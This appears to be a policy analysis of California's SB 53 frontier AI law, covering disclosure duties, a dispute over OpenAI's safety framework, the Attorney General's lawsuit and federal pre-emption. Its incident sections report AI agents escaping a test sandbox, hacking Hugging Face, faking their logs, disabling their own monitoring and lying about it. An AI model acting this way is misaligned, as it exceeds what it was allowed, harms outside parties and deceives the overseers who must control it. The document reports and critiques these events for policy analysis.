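The sponsors had promised "visibility" into developers' safety practices, as Woodside put it in Encode's July 2025 press release. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group, argued that visibility would not be enough because SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also objected that the law sets no minimum for those commitments, so a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

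The whistleblower protections are also narrow. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments that limited who qualifies.

An early test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the precautions that risky models need. The framework calls for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

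OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive measure of autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

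Disclosure did part of what the sponsors wanted in this case. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, and under SB 53 the alleged lapse was a possible violation of the law, not just a possible embarrassment. But OpenAI interpreted its own rule and judged whether its model fell under it, and no outsider had the authority to settle either point. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the dispute is publicly known. The audits that Wiener dropped from the bill would not have helped yet, since they were due to start in 2030.

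The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes may predate the law. According to the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 would allow them anyway if the company publishes and justifies them. Anthropic had endorsed the bill partly because it feared that companies would cut back their safety programmes without such a law.

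There is a little evidence in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company paused some internal work on the model while it strengthened security. A safety framework should lead to this kind of response, but the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the attack is a more likely cause than SB 53.

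The attack also showed the limits of outside checks that a company controls. OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, which SB 53 did not require. But it restricted them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

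### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

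Some of the alleged conduct is nevertheless close to what SB 53 prohibits. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, though those policies may go beyond the framework that SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

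Bonta may have chosen older laws over SB 53 because he wanted a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which those laws offer and SB 53's penalty provisions do not. The size of the fines doesn't explain his choice, since SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair competition law.

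The suit also gives the best available measure of what voluntary disclosure leaves out. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to the complaint.

Nobody can yet say how companies would have behaved without SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had amended the bill, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

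### The incident duty and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI, they inferred that it might have the answers to the test.

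Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The intruders accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the attack caused none of these. Legislators had deliberately narrowed the law through amendments. In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

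The remaining category covers deception aimed at a developer's controls or monitoring. It requires "materially increased catastrophic risk" rather than an injury, and it exempts tests designed to provoke deception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is debatable because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The faked logs also look like deception aimed at monitoring. It is harder to tell whether an event increased the risk enough to qualify, and the developer makes that judgement first.

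OpenAI disclosed a closer case on 20 October. Agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents seem to have been doing ordinary work, in which case the exemption for tests would not apply. But the law covers deception used to subvert monitoring, and the agent that lied may have done so only to hide what it had already done. The other case may have involved no deception.

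It is also unclear whether either case showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that doesn't know why its model lied can hardly be confident about the risk, yet the law lets the developer decide whether the event is reportable. The bill's July 2025 text didn't require a materially increased risk, so the false denial would have been much easier to classify as reportable.

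No known source shows whether OpenAI reported either case to OES, and the public may never find out. OES must produce annual reports on incidents from January 2027, but the information in them will be anonymised and aggregated. Every three months, large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries could have warned the state about the models OpenAI was testing, but they are confidential.

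OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that disable OpenAI's own monitoring, even though without it, a developer is less likely to notice the next attack.

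The argument for a narrow duty is that OES could not make good use of many minor reports. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. The concern is reasonable, but reports of about 80 losses of control at a leading developer would not overwhelm a state agency. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their view carries extra weight because they broadly support the law, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the Working Group.

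Wiener's assessment became less favourable over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that the bill had been right.

### Smaller and foreign developers

The incidents known so far give little support to the industry's objection that a developer's size is a poor guide to danger. The companies that disclosed break-ins by their models were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all major developers. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty because the law defines an incident narrowly, and a threshold based on capability would not have changed that.

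But the known cases depend largely on what companies choose to reveal, so they are not a fair sample. In July, KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers could have had similar incidents even though they had not reported any. Meta disclosed one within days. A small company would probably face less pressure to disclose that its model had misbehaved.

Wiener has acknowledged that many powerful models are beyond the reach of any law like SB 53. He told Mission Local that "countless" open models, many from overseas, were already free to download and modify, and that "we don't fully understand how these models behave". SB 53's definition of a frontier developer makes no exception for foreign companies, but California would find it harder to investigate or fine a company abroad. It would have even less control over copies people had already downloaded.

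Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies the law covers. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on outside analysts' estimates when it said that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, it must consider how easily outsiders can verify which companies are covered. A record of incidents at developers below the thresholds would best test the industry's objection, but the law doesn't require developers below the computing threshold to report incidents.

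### A federal standard

In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI to replace a patchwork of state rules, and a month later he issued an executive order to that end (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would let the federal government pre-empt, or override, state AI laws for three years (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026).

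Accounts conflict on how much state law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override certain California and Illinois laws, while Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its pre-emption "sweeping". He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption. In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress.

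In February 2026 Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had called it "woefully inadequate" for that purpose. The group wanted a federal law to include outside verification, a process for setting safety standards, and emergency powers for the government. It also wanted an agency authorized to update the law's scope, because Congress may take years to amend a statute, while California's legislature can do so fairly easily.

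The Hugging Face attack strengthens this last argument. If Congress had copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the gap in incident reporting would have become national, and California could not have closed it. The group's president, Brad Carson, similarly complained that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax. A federal law that left states free to add duties would avoid the problem, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

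The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York could therefore have challenged a developer for an inadequate protocol even if the developer had been honest about it, which California cannot do under SB 53.

The law New York eventually enacted seems closer to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. So SB 53 has become a model for other states, even without a federal law.

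### Secure AI Project since the signing

Secure AI Project's own view of the law's first year is hard to establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's critique links to an October 2025 post by Woodside, apparently as its source for Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". If so, Woodside publicized the governor's doubts soon after the signing. That would be consistent with wanting a stronger law, but it wouldn't show that Woodside agreed with the remark.

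Encode has been much more outspoken. Besides disputing OpenAI's reading of its framework, Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. Although the two groups co-sponsored SB 53, his comments are not evidence of what Secure AI Project thinks. No known statement from Secure AI Project shows whether it supports OpenAI's proposed changes, a broader definition of a critical safety incident, or a federal law that would override SB 53.
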